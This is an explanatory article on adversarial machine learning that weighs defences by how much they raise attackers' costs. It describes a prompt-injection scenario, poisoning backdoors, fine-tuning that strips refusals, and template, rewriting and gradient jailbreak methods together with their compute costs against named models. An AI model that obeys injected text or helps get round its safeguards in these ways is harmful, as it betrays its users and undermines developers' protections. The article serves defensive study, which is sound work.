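# Hardening machine learning systems against attack by raising the attacker's costs

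## Attacks on machine learning systems and the aim of making them costly

In machine learning, a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A spam filter learns from messages that people have marked as junk, and a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns from a very large body of text. The resulting program is called a model, and what it has learned is stored in its parameters (or weights), the numbers that training adjusts. Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people attack these systems and how owners can defend them.

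No known defence makes a machine learning system impossible to attack, so much of the field aims to make an attack cost more than it returns. Attack cost here means the time, skill, computing power, queries to the system, data, accounts and money an attacker must spend to succeed, plus the risk of detection. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) takes this attitude from the computer scientist Butler Lampson, who pointed out that no real-world system is perfectly secure. Security in practice means making a successful attack harder and weighing the cost of protection against the cost of recovery.

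### The main kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks (NIST, 2025) mentions two well-known cases: stop signs that a vision model classifies as speed limit signs, and glasses that cause a face recognition system to misidentify the wearer. The alteration can be so slight that a person looking at the image sees nothing odd.

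Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer anyway. The Indian Express' *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* describes how researchers in Italy used poetic language to get 31 AI systems to ignore their safety controls.

An attacker can use prompt injection without ever talking to the model. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page, and the page's author has hidden a line in it telling the assistant to forward the user's email. If the assistant does so, it has treated a stranger's text as an order from its user. The weakness persists because language models have trouble distinguishing instructions from the material they are working on. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026), prompt injection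 became a recurring cause of real incidents during 2025, and OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, ranked it first among the risks of language models.

Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. Suppose a developer gathers labelled photographs of road signs from the public web, and an attacker uploads pictures of stop signs with a yellow sticker on them, each labelled as a speed limit sign. The trained model may read ordinary stop signs correctly but misread any that carry the sticker. Researchers call this planted response a backdoor.

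In model extraction, a rival copies the model behind a paid service by sending it a long series of inputs, recording the outputs, and training its own model to reproduce them.

The last kind of attack retrains the model instead of tricking it. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain. An attacker can continue the training with examples in which the model complies, and the refusals that the developer trained in may weaken or disappear. Closed models are exposed to a similar attack when the vendor lets customers fine-tune them, which means adapting them to the customers' own data. Help Net Security, citing Stanford's Trustworthy AI Research Lab, reports that fine-tuning attacks bypassed the safeguards of Claude Haiku in 72 percent of cases and those of GPT-4o in 57 percent. GPT-4o is now several generations old. The vendor of a closed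 model can inspect the fine-tuning job, but nobody inspects what happens to a downloaded copy of an open-weight model.

### Threat models and access

How much effort and money each of these attacks takes depends on the attacker. Security engineers therefore begin with a threat model, which describes who the attackers are, what they want, what they know and what access they have. For systems that classify or predict, NIST's taxonomy sorts attackers' aims into stopping the system from working for other people, making it produce wrong results, and getting private information about the training data or the model. It also lists the capabilities each attack requires. Model extraction requires only the ability to send queries, while a backdoor like the yellow-sticker one requires the attacker to plant training data and later put the sticker on a real sign.

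A threat model that does not fit real attackers can make a defence look stronger than it is. Most research on adversarial examples had assumed that the attacker makes only tiny changes to an image's pixels. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) argue in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* that most relevant attackers cannot make such small changes to what a deployed model receives, and that attackers do not have to keep their changes small. In one experiment they cite, researchers made an autonomous vehicle stop or veer out of its lane by projecting images of stop signs, pedestrians and lane markers onto and around a road. A defence against tiny pixel changes is not guaranteed to stop this kind of attack.

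Attacking a model takes much less work with access to its parameters. An attacker who can read them, which is called white-box access, can calculate which small change to an input would push the output furthest in the desired direction. Evtimov and colleagues call this the most efficient way to generate adversarial examples. They note that an attacker with black-box access, who can only send inputs and see outputs, has to estimate that change, generally with many more queries.

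Keeping a model secret raises the attacker's costs, but Papernot thinks it raises them only a little, because the model may not stay secret. An insider can leak it, or an attacker can reverse-engineer the software of a device that runs it. Model extraction also makes secrecy less effective. An attacker can build a local copy by querying the original, then prepare the attack on the copy. The attack will often work on the original too, since different models tend to make many of the same mistakes. With an open-weight model, everyone has white-box access from the day of its release.

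### The work factor

People judged protections by the effort needed to defeat them long before this field existed. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed eight design principles for secure systems, including denying access by default and not relying on a secret design for security. It added two more principles familiar from physical security. One was the work factor, by which a designer compares the cost of getting around a protection with the resources of a likely attacker.

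The principle works well for passwords. Four lower-case letters allow 26⁴, or 456,976, combinations, which a computer with unlimited guesses can try almost instantly. Eight letters allow 26⁸, or about 209 billion, so adding four letters multiplies the attacker's work by 456,976.

Saltzer and Schroeder nevertheless cautioned that the work factor applies only imperfectly to computer systems. Looking back on their 1975 list, Smith (2012) explains that attackers in the 1970s often got in by finding a flaw, which did not seem to be a matter of systematic trial and error, so designers could not calculate the number of tries needed. By 2012, Smith reports, most analysts and developers had embraced the principle because the profession had gained enough experience with other kinds of weakness to apply it to them. He still found it difficult to compare the effort that different attacks require. Guessing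 an encryption key and scanning a network for a vulnerable server are both searches by trial and error, but they take such different amounts of effort that a designer can learn little about one from a figure for the other.

The 1975 caution fits machine learning rather well, because a language model has no key length from which to calculate how long it will resist attack. A jailbreak is a flaw that somebody has to find, and an expert may search for weeks while an amateur may find one by luck in an afternoon.

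Papernot, who applied the 1975 principles to machine learning, wrote in 2018 that early research on evading classifiers had considered the attacker's costs but that most recent work no longer did. He attributed this to the surge of interest in image classifiers, whose inputs a researcher can usually alter instantly and at will, which makes attacks seem to take no effort. He gave the example of a CAPTCHA (the puzzle a website uses to tell people from programs) designed without regard to the work factor and built to be too hard for any model. It achieves little, because attackers can pay people very small sums to solve the puzzles in bulk.

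He also argued that the attacker's job is much easier when the defender has to commit first. A company that hides a watermark in its model to recognise stolen copies must choose the watermark before release, and a thief can then study the model and try to remove it. With a backdoor, the attacker commits first, and the developer can take its time working on the suspect model.

### Making attackers spend more than defenders

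Evtimov and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, came to the work factor by examining deployed machine learning systems with millions of users, with full access to the internals. They assumed that perfect security is usually impossible, and they ask designers to find defenses where a small effort forces a disproportionately large effort on the attacker.

The paper's most useful observation is that adversaries seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even when they knew every software component and the model's architecture, parameters and configuration. Because failed attempts give the defender a chance to respond, the paper proposes lockouts, in which the system stops feeding inputs to the model and stops revealing its responses after several "wrong" inputs. A cash machine works on the same principle when it keeps a card after three wrong PINs.

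That observation comes from the team's experience with unnamed systems, and the paper gives no count of attempts. An attacker with white-box access can also get round a lockout by practising on a private copy until an input works there. The lockout then catches only failures caused by differences between the copy and the real system. The team leaves open how much lockouts add to the attacker's work and calls for research on it.

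Evtimov and colleagues' second proposal is to give models inputs that are hard to forge. A cloud service that accepts uploaded images is the easiest to attack, because the attacker can replace the picture. A camera that films a real scene is harder to deceive. The attacker must either project a false object, which takes particular conditions or expensive equipment, or make a physical object that fools the model, which takes knowledge of machine learning and of the model's internals. Depth sensors are harder still to deceive, since the objects that mislead them are more conspicuous and harder to manufacture. None of this makes an attack impossible, and the team does not claim that it does.

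Combining different kinds of sensor should make attacks harder, because one forged object then has to fool all of them at once. Video also helps, because physical adversarial objects were unstable over time in the team's experiments. In some frames the model's prediction came very close to what the attacker wanted, and in others it was far off. A prediction that changes sharply from frame to frame may therefore be a sign of an attack.

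However, one of the team's findings counts against adding more components. The vulnerabilities they found were often in the ordinary program code that combined the outputs of several models, and every extra sensor or checking model adds more of this code. If one model failed to stop an invalid input, the models downstream acted on data they weren't fit to handle. The paper's recommendation that designers have several models check one another is sensible, but the paper offers no measurement to support it and elsewhere lists as an open question whether more models working together increase the attacker's work.

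### Vassilev's argument that some prompt always gets through

Evtimov and colleagues assumed that perfect protection was out of reach, and Vassilev (2025) has tried to prove this for language models. NIST had already noted that cryptographers can prove certain algorithms secure under stated conditions, but that nobody has such proofs for the machine learning algorithms in wide use. Developers adopt most defences because they appear to work. *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, by Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, goes further and argues that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every prompt. He uses "guardrails" to mean safeguards in general, including policies, technical controls and monitoring. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026.

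The argument extends a result of the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that no finite set of consistent rules can prove every true statement of mathematics. Vassilev uses Gregory Chaitin's later version, which concerns the length of computer programs.

He first assumes an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. A policy Π defines a set Γ of unacceptable prompts and blocks them. Γ is infinite because adding harmless words to a forbidden prompt gives a longer forbidden prompt. The guardrails act as a checker C(T, p), which returns 1 if and only if the statement T is true and p is a proof of T that the checker can verify. The theorem is that, for any checker, some true statement T has C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p.

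To prove it, let T be the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits", where n is a whole number. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so T is true of infinitely many prompts in the infinite set Γ. Suppose a program goes through the prompts in Γ and all possible proofs, in order of length, and outputs the first x for which the checker confirms T. Only the number n in this program varies, and it takes about log₂ n bits to write down, so for large n the program is far shorter than n bits. If it output a prompt x, T would be false of x even though the checker had confirmed it. So the program runs for ever without output, and the checker confirms none of these infinitely many truths.

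Real systems limit prompt length. Vassilev repeats the argument for these systems, assuming that the number of possible prompts is finite but enormous, that there are far fewer guardrails than potentially harmful prompts, and that program code can be practically unlimited in size.

The mathematics about program length follows a well-known pattern, but the step from there to security is much weaker. The checker cannot confirm a fact about the length of the programs that output a prompt, and a filter does not need that fact to block the prompt. The prompts in the proof even come from Γ, which by definition holds the prompts that the policy blocks. The paper concludes from the theorem that there are prompts that evade any policy, but gives no argument connecting the two.

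The claim is also too broad, because it fails for trivial systems. A system that refuses everything has a finite set of guardrails (a single rule), and no prompt defeats it. The same is true of a system that can only return one of ten approved answers. Vassilev defines alignment as processing acceptable prompts as well as blocking the others, which would exclude a system that always refuses, but the proof never uses the requirement to process acceptable prompts. The conclusion is probably true of any system useful enough to answer open-ended questions in ordinary language, though the proof does not establish this.

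When prompts have limited length, the number of bad ones is finite, so a guardrail that held the complete list would block them all. Vassilev answers that there are not enough resources on Earth to test so many strings. He is surely right, but this is a claim about defenders' resources and does not follow from logic alone.

The informal part of the paper is more persuasive. People can express one intention in practically unlimited ways, and many requests have no single correct reading. Someone who asks how people break bank encryption may want history, an academic discussion of cryptography or instructions for a theft. A finite set of rules will misclassify some of these requests.

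Even if the conclusion is true, it means only that a successful prompt exists, and it doesn't include an estimate of the effort needed to find one. It would hold whether a state agency needed two years to find the prompt or a teenager found it in an hour. Every password-protected account also has a string that opens it, and the account is protected because finding that string takes a long time. Vassilev stresses that his proof gives attackers no method for finding such a prompt, and he thinks this leaves defenders room to harden their systems.

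In a NIST release of June 2026, he describes the goal as a state where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources", which he expects to require constant updates and searches for weaknesses. He compares this to zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that only the finder knows about and which, in conventional software, have often taken the resources of a nation state. Language models still seem some way from that goal. Matt Fredrikson, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who also runs an AI security company, told The Indian Express that determined individuals can bypass guardrails, "sometimes without significant effort".

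Vassilev's goal compares the cost of an attack with the attacker's resources. Evtimov and colleagues suggest comparing it with what the attacker stands to gain. Even a well-funded attacker may pass over a target that would return less than the attack costs. Defenders can therefore raise the cost of an attack by making the model harder to fool, screening its inputs and outputs, or restricting queries and access. They can also reduce what an attacker gains from a successful attack. For example, an email assistant that must ask its user before sending anything may be as easy to trick as one that sends freely, but the attacker gains much less.

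## When an attack pays: the attacker's costs and gains

An attacker who works for money can estimate beforehand whether an attack is worth making. Suppose they find a way past a filter and use it N times. Each use costs c and succeeds with probability p, and each success brings in G. Finding the method cost F, which they paid once. There is also a chance q that somebody catches them, and then they lose L through a fine, closed accounts or prison. Their expected profit is

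N(pG − c) − F − qL

The one-time cost F covers research, failed attempts and any tool the attacker has to write. The per-use cost c covers expenses that recur with every attempt, such as a query fee or a fresh account.

In an invented example, F is 2,000 dollars, c is 1 dollar, p is 0.5, G is 10 dollars and q is zero. Each use brings in 5 dollars on average and costs 1 dollar, so the attacker nets 4 dollars per use and needs 500 uses to recover the 2,000 dollars. The table shows how changing one of these values affects the number of uses needed.

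| Change to the example | Uses needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 500 |
| F doubles to 4,000 dollars | 1,000 |
| G falls by half to 5 dollars | 1,334 |
| A 10 percent chance of losing 5,000 dollars | 625 |
| c rises to 5 dollars | No number is enough |

An attacker can recover any one-time cost F with enough uses, unless the cost per use c reaches the average gain per use pG. The attacker then earns nothing on the average use, however many uses there are. A small charge per attempt can therefore do more against a spammer who sends millions of messages than a large one-time obstacle. An attacker who plans only a few uses cares mostly about F.

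The defender can also cut N. If a patch closes the hole after 200 uses, the attacker has earned back only 800 of the 2,000 dollars and loses 1,200. But a high discovery cost F protects a system only while the discoverer keeps the method private, because an attacker who copies it from a public forum has no F to recover and makes a profit, on average, from the first use.

The formula simplifies by treating q as fixed, although heavy use of a method usually makes detection more likely, and by assuming that the attacker cares only about the average result.

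### Spam filters and the cost of a disguise

Researchers first applied this kind of cost-benefit analysis in machine learning to study spam. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer, each with costs and gains. The spammer starts with a message that the filter would block, looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that would get it through, and makes them only if they cost less than the spammer gains from delivery. Part of the cost is damage to the message, since an advertisement that is changed too much no longer sells the product.

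In the tests, a delivered spam message was worth 20 units to the spammer and each added word cost 1, so adding up to about 20 words was worthwhile. The filter was naive Bayes, a simple method that adds up the evidence from each word as if the words were independent. The collection had 2,893 messages, 481 of them spam. The filter missed 94 of the spam messages when they were unaltered and all 481 once the spammer had added words. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, at 1 unit each, the filter missed 408.

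Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounts for how the spammer weighs effort against gain. For each innocent-looking message, it estimates how likely the message is to be ordinary spam disguised with little effort. This filter missed 93 of the padded messages and 164 of those with synonyms.

These results depend on the generous assumption that each side knows the other's costs, and that the spammer knows the original filter in full but doesn't expect it to change. When the team let both sides adapt over many rounds of word-adding, the adapted filter still did better than the plain one in every round, but the two sides never reached a stable point. Words that looked innocent became suspicious once spammers used them, then came to look innocent again after spammers dropped them.

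Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that real spammers rarely know the filter. They have to learn about it by sending test messages to an account behind it and seeing which arrive. Lowd and Meek gave the attacker a cost function over inputs,

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

where xᵃ is the message the spammer would most like to send, xᵢ is the value of feature i in the altered message x, and aᵢ is the cost of changing that feature by one unit. Removing the product's name would cost more than removing an ordinary word. The attacker begins with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes. Lowd and Meek then asked how many queries the attacker needs to find a message that passes and costs at most k times the cheapest one possible. They treat the task as feasible if the number of queries is polynomial, which means that it grows like a fixed power of the problem's size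 and does not double with every added feature.

Their main results concern linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. Many spam filters work this way. If the features are continuous, the attacker can use polynomially many queries to find an evasion whose cost is as close as they like to the minimum. The lowest-cost evasion changes only the feature that moves the total furthest per unit of cost, so the attacker only needs to estimate the weights well enough to identify that feature.

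If each feature is a yes or no, such as whether a word is present, and every change takes the same effort, the attacker can find an evasion that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. Lowd and Meek also proved that finding out whether a given yes-or-no feature matters can be NP-complete, meaning that it belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient general method. So an attacker can find a low-effort way round a filter without working out how the whole filter behaves.

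Some classifiers resist this search. If a filter passes exactly two messages, an attacker who knows only the one that costs more to use can find the other only by luck or by trying an exponential number of possibilities, much like guessing a password. But a filter that blocks all other mail is useless, so the example has little bearing on practical systems.

To test their method, Lowd and Meek trained naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters (another linear kind) on 500,000 Hotmail messages and simulated spammers who could change words from lists of different sizes. Depending on the filter and the list, the median search took between 9,000 and 261,000 queries, and the median disguise changed between 10 and 34 words. More than half the disguises changed at most 17 percent more words than necessary, and the worst changed 50 percent more. These figures exclude the 16.3 percent of runs against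 naive Bayes and the 27.6 percent against maximum entropy in which the simulated spammer never found a place to start. However, Lowd and Meek chose a method that was easy to analyse, and they expected a spammer with knowledge of the field to need far fewer queries.

The test messages count toward F because the spammer sends them only once. The changed words weaken the advertisement, so they reduce G every time the spammer sends it. Naive Bayes took more test messages and more changed words to beat than the other filter. Whether the spammer recovers F also depends on how long the filter stays the same. Lowd and Meek left open whether knowledge of the current filter would help against a retrained one.

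### When a defence costs more than it saves

Defences have costs too. Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, built a game in which both sides act only when it pays. Their attacker has initial costs, ongoing costs and rewards, much as in the formula above. Let O be the cost of one attempt, R₊ the reward for a success and R₋ the loss from a failure. Attacking pays when the success rate is above

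(O + R₋) / (R₊ + R₋)

The initial costs are missing because the attacker has already paid them. With the earlier invented figures and no penalty for failure, the threshold is 10 percent. A defence that cut the success rate from 50 to 15 percent would therefore not stop someone who already had the method, though it might well discourage a newcomer who still had to find it.

Samsinger and colleagues conclude that, in practice, a rational attacker will attack whenever there is even a slight chance of success, because attempts require few resources and are rarely punished.

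They then ask whether a defence is worth using. Every defence against adversarial examples proposed by then made the model less accurate on honest inputs. The best known, adversarial training, adds adversarial examples to the training data. On a standard collection of small photographs, it lowered one model's accuracy on unaltered images from 95.2 to 87.3 percent. If all errors are equally harmful, the undefended model does better overall unless attackers alter more than about 17 percent of the images. For another set of defended models, the threshold was about 10 percent, and the version its developers had recommended was the best choice only above about 30 percent.

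The general rule is to leave the classifier undefended when the share of inputs that attackers can alter is at most

Δacc / (Δacc + Δrob)

Here Δacc is the accuracy lost on honest inputs and Δrob is the accuracy gained on altered ones. A defence that loses about 8 points and gains about 40 breaks even when 8/48, or about 17 percent, of inputs are altered. Samsinger and colleagues suggest that the real share may be as low as 1 percent, which would rule out most of the defences they examined.

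That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that all errors cost the same. If a successful attack costs the defender 100 times as much as an ordinary error, the break-even share in the round-number example falls to about 0.2 percent. The model also fixes the maximum share of altered inputs in advance, but an undefended system that is profitable to attack would presumably draw more attackers.

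The model has a bigger gap for a defender who wants to raise attack costs, because a defence in it can lower the attacker's success rate but cannot make an attempt more expensive. Samsinger and colleagues acknowledge this simplification and mention costlier attempts, smaller rewards and stronger law enforcement as other ways to make attacks unprofitable.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) give similar advice to companies in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. They call a model robust if an adversary cannot easily subvert it. Their basic calculation assumes that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model errs no more often on attacks than on honest inputs. If all errors cost the same, the robust model is worth having only if it loses less accuracy than the ordinary model's accuracy multiplied by the share of inputs that are attacks.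 For example, if the ordinary model is 95 percent accurate and 1 percent of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05 percent accurate. Adversarial training lost 7.9 points in the example above, far more than the 0.95 points allowed here. Training a robust model can also take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation.

Raff and colleagues believe that most companies face few such attacks because attackers usually have easier options. Someone who wants to change a patient's diagnosis can alter the medical record, which is much less work than altering a scan undetected. Attackers with imperfect knowledge also do worse than laboratory results suggest. In one study that Raff and colleagues cite, they succeeded at most 33 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for attackers with full knowledge.

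Often the best remedy lies outside the model. Fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a tax office's face recognition and obtained $77 million through false invoices. Raff and colleagues suggest having people register in person and giving them a cryptographic key.

A critic can use Raff and colleagues' own formula to argue against them. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the robust model in their example can lose about 8.7 points of accuracy and still break even. Raff and colleagues say that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, as when a fraudster moves a loan to a country that won't help recover it. They also set the rates for different kinds of attack largely by judgment, and they expect these rates to change. If a company improves only its ordinary security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in.

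Their advice seems sound for a company whose classifier is rarely exposed to outsiders. They make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models end up in other firms' products. An assistant that reads strangers' emails probably belongs on that list too, because the emails could contain prompt injections. Their case studies cover older kinds of systems, such as malware detectors and face recognition.

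### What real attackers spend

The best evidence that attackers look for methods that take little effort comes from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). White-box attackers compute gradients to find the most effective small change to an input, and much academic work assumes that attackers do this. The team, from universities and companies including Meta and Norton, started with 9,174 phishing pages that a commercial detector had difficulty classifying in July 2022. They went through about 4,600 before they had 100 that might be adversarial examples. Most of the 100 used crude tricks such as blurred or cropped logos, which phishers have used for decades and which require no knowledge of the model.

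The team also studied a 2021 contest in which participants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. Four teams achieved a perfect score. The winners, two specialists, used the fewest queries (320) but finished on day 42. The runners-up used 343 queries. The third-placed contestant worked alone, used 608 queries and finished on day 12. The fourth-placed team used 9,982 and probably automated most of its work. The 42 days overstate the winners' effort, since they waited to see how others were doing and the contest rewarded low query counts. Even so, the example shows that an attacker can save queries by putting in more time and expertise, so a query count alone can understate the effort behind an attack.

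Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that a threat model should include what the attack costs and whether a simpler attack would achieve the same goal. Of the 88 papers they reviewed from leading security conferences, 27 percent did not mention economics. In a discussion they quote, the head of AI at the security company Sophos said that for a criminal business, computing an adversarial example is cheap, and the expensive part is building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no obvious feature in common. This engineering makes up most of F in the profit formula.

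The phishing evidence comes only from pages about which the detector was uncertain, however, so it excludes any attack that made the detector confidently accept a page. The researchers also concede that they cannot prove how any particular page was made.

A more general argument for testing against the strongest attacker imaginable is that a threat model built on cost needs figures for the attacker's skill, gains and risk of arrest, which defenders mostly have to guess. The figures can also go out of date as soon as somebody publishes a tool that automates the difficult part of an attack. A defence that holds against a white-box attacker with plenty of computing power does not depend on such guesses. Defenders probably need both kinds of test, using cost to decide which weakness to fix first.

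### Attackers who go elsewhere or do not want money

The profit formula describes one target at a time, but an attacker who can choose between targets will take the most profitable one. Suppose two companies run the same kind of filter and an attacker expects to use a method 1,500 times, with the other figures as in the first example. Attacking either company earns 4,000 dollars in profit. If one company doubles the discovery cost to 4,000 dollars, attacking it still earns 2,000, but the attacker now prefers the other. The first company's defence protects it by moving the attacks to the other company, so it doesn't prevent any attacks overall.

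How much hardening one model deters an attacker depends on what the attacker wants. A thief who wants one firm's customer records cannot get them from another firm, but may bribe an employee instead of attacking the model. Someone who wants a language model's help with a crime can use any model capable of giving it, so their cost is that of attacking the least protected of these models. Making one model very hard to jailbreak may only send them to another. An open-weight model with weak safeguards can remain the cheaper option for years, because nobody can recall the copies.

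Other attackers have no interest in profit. In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages, for no obvious financial gain. Raff and colleagues treat governments as a special case because their adversaries include other states, which have enormous resources and can try many kinds of attack at once. One could still define G for a state or a prankster as the value they place on success, but a defender has little hope of estimating it. A state's operatives may also be beyond the reach of foreign police, which makes L small.

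Higher costs can still stop such people by exceeding their resources. Raising F from 2,000 to 50,000 dollars would make an attack too expensive for most pranksters, however much they enjoyed the idea, but an intelligence service that badly wanted a single success would pay the higher amount.

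## How the cost of an attack is measured

Researchers usually measure how well a language model withstands jailbreaks by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which an attack works within a set number of attempts. This rate does not measure how much effort the attack took. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models that receive the same request to write a defamatory article about a public figure. One complies immediately, while the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth attempt. In a test that allows ten attempts, both models have an attack success rate of 100 percent, even though the second took ten times as many attempts to break.

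Counting attempts only partly solves the problem, because some attempts take much more work than others. An attacker can paste in a ready-made prompt in seconds, but one step of an automated search may run the model more than a hundred times. Researchers have therefore also measured attacks in computing power, effort per success, money and expert time. Some of these figures are estimates of c, the cost of each use in the profit formula, because the attacker has to start again for every harmful request. Others are estimates of F, the one-time cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which the attacker can reuse on most requests in a domain.

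### Computing power

Ehghaghi and colleagues count the floating-point operations (FLOPs) in an attack, meaning the additions and multiplications that the computer performs. They prefer this count to running time, which depends heavily on the hardware and how the programmer has set it up. When a model with N parameters processes L tokens (words or pieces of words), it performs about

2NL

operations. A model with 7 billion parameters that writes a 250-token reply therefore performs about 3.5 trillion operations, or 3.5 TFLOPs. Computing gradients takes roughly twice as many operations as an ordinary run. The total for an attack also includes any second model that writes the prompts, and a judge model that decides whether each reply is harmful.

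The team gives an attack a budget of up to ten steps. For each budget, they record the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded and the average computing power used per request. They plot the share against the computing power to get a risk-compute curve. Their main summary figure is the computing power at which the curve first reaches 50 percent.

Suppose an attack is run on 100 harmful requests, and each step uses 10 TFLOPs per request. The first step succeeds on 20 requests, at an average of 10 TFLOPs per request. The attack then retries only the other 80, which raises the average across all 100 requests to 18 TFLOPs. If 20 more succeed, the success rate reaches 40 percent. A third step on the remaining 60 raises the average to 24 TFLOPs, and if 15 of those succeed, the success rate reaches 55 percent. The attack therefore needs an average of 24 TFLOPs per request to reach a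 50 percent success rate.

The team tested three attacks on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and repeated each test ten times. The template attack inserts the request into one of eight prewritten prompts that disguise it. The rewriting attack uses a second language model to read each refusal and rewrite the prompt. The gradient attack needs white-box access and adds a string of characters to the request. It adjusts the string step by step, testing 128 possible changes at a time. The table shows the compute, in TFLOPs, that each attack needed to reach 50 percent success.

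| Model | Gradient attack | Rewriting attack | Template attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Tulu 3, before further training | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Tulu 3, after example answers | Not reached | Not reached | 52.4 |
| Tulu 3, after preference training | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
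| Tulu 3, final version | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

The gradient attack takes 20 times as much compute on the largest Qwen2.5 model as on the smallest, but the template attack takes only 2.8 times as much. The gradient attack's success rate within ten steps falls from 99 to 73 percent, and the template attack's from 99 to 94 percent. An attacker free to choose would use templates, so the compute needed to attack the largest model is closer to the template attack's 22.8 TFLOPs than to the gradient attack's 399.7.

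Much of the 20-fold rise would have occurred even if the larger model were no harder to fool, because a model with 14 times the parameters takes about 14 times as many operations to run. In the template figures, most of the 8.2 TFLOPs for the smallest model must come from the judge, since a reply from that model takes only about 0.25 TFLOPs by the team's own formula. The judge has 8 billion parameters and is the same for every target, and an attacker who reads the replies personally would not need it.

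Safety training had uneven effects on Tulu 3, an open-weight model family whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Once the model had learned from example answers, neither the gradient attack nor the rewriting attack reached 50 percent success within ten steps. Two later stages, which trained the model on people's preferences between answers and then rewarded it for solving tasks with checkable solutions, undid part of this gain. Between the example-answer stage and the final version, the template attack's success rate rose from 50 to 90 percent, and its cost to reach 50 percent fell by half. The final version, which is the one developers normally release, therefore cost less to attack than an earlier one. Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that the preference data contained few attacks and that the last stage gave too little weight to refusals.

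Extra safety training on Qwen3-4B raised the cost of the rewriting attack by about 40 percent and cut its success rate from 98 to 75 percent. It barely changed the cost of the template attack, and it raised the gradient attack's success rate from 36 to 67 percent. The team attributes that increase to the model having trained on attacks in ordinary language, while the gradient attack produces strings that look nothing like ordinary language. For the safety-trained model, the cost of the template attack varied about fivefold by subject. It was highest for harassment and lowest for computer intrusion, so an average over all subjects would overstate the protection against someone who wants help with hacking.

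The team also measured how well the gradient attack carries over from one model to another. Strings optimised on the smallest Qwen2.5 model worked on 15 percent of requests to Qwen3-8B. More steps on the small model barely raised this share.

All of these costs are tiny in absolute terms. A data-centre graphics processor (GPU) can perform roughly 300 trillion operations per second at full speed, so 400 TFLOPs would take it less than two seconds. Real programs run well below full speed, so the reported running times are a more realistic guide. A gradient attack on 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one GPU, or 54 to 180 seconds per request for up to ten steps. If the GPU rents for 2 dollars an hour, 180 seconds cost 10 cents, which would not deter anyone. The metric can rank models and attacks by computing cost, but a 20-fold increase from a fraction of a cent is still only a few cents.

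An entry marked "not reached" means only that the attack had not succeeded on half the requests after ten steps, not that the model is secure. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. None of the attacks adapted to a defence, which can make a defence look harder to beat than it is.

### Effort per success

In the invented example above, the average of 24 TFLOPs covers all 100 requests, including the 45 on which the attack failed. An attacker cares more about the cost of each success, which is 24 divided by 0.55, or about 44 TFLOPs. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, use this calculation to measure defences:

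cost per success = average effort per request / attack success rate

The team can measure effort in any unit that suits the attack, such as conversation turns or separate attempts. If the unit is dollars, an attacker can compare the cost per success directly with G, the gain from a success. The team then divides the effort per success against the defended model by the effort per success against the same model without the defence. A ratio of 1 means that the defence adds nothing to the attacker's effort.

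TRACE is a defence that trains a model to look for signs of manipulation across a whole conversation before writing each reply. In one test, an automated attacker had up to ten attempts at each harmful request. Against the undefended model, Llama 3.1 8B, it averaged 3.5 attempts per request and succeeded on 90.8 percent of requests, or 3.9 attempts per success. Against the defended model, it averaged 8.0 attempts per request and succeeded on 38.3 percent, or 20.9 attempts per success. The defence therefore increased the attempts needed per success by a factor of about 5.4. The success rate fell by a factor of 2.4, so measuring it alone would miss more than half of this increase.

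Miah and colleagues calculated the ratio for seven attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns of conversation. TRACE had ratios from 3.1 to 121.9, while STAIR, the strongest alternative overall, had ratios from 1.6 to 8.1. Llama Guard, a separate filter model that they adapted to conversations, had a ratio of 1.0 against two of the attacks.

The ratio of 121.9 is much less certain than it looks because it is based on only two successes in 120 requests, or 1.7 percent. With three successes the ratio would have been about 81, and with one it would have been about 244. With none, the formula divides by zero. The measure is therefore least reliable for the defences that work best.

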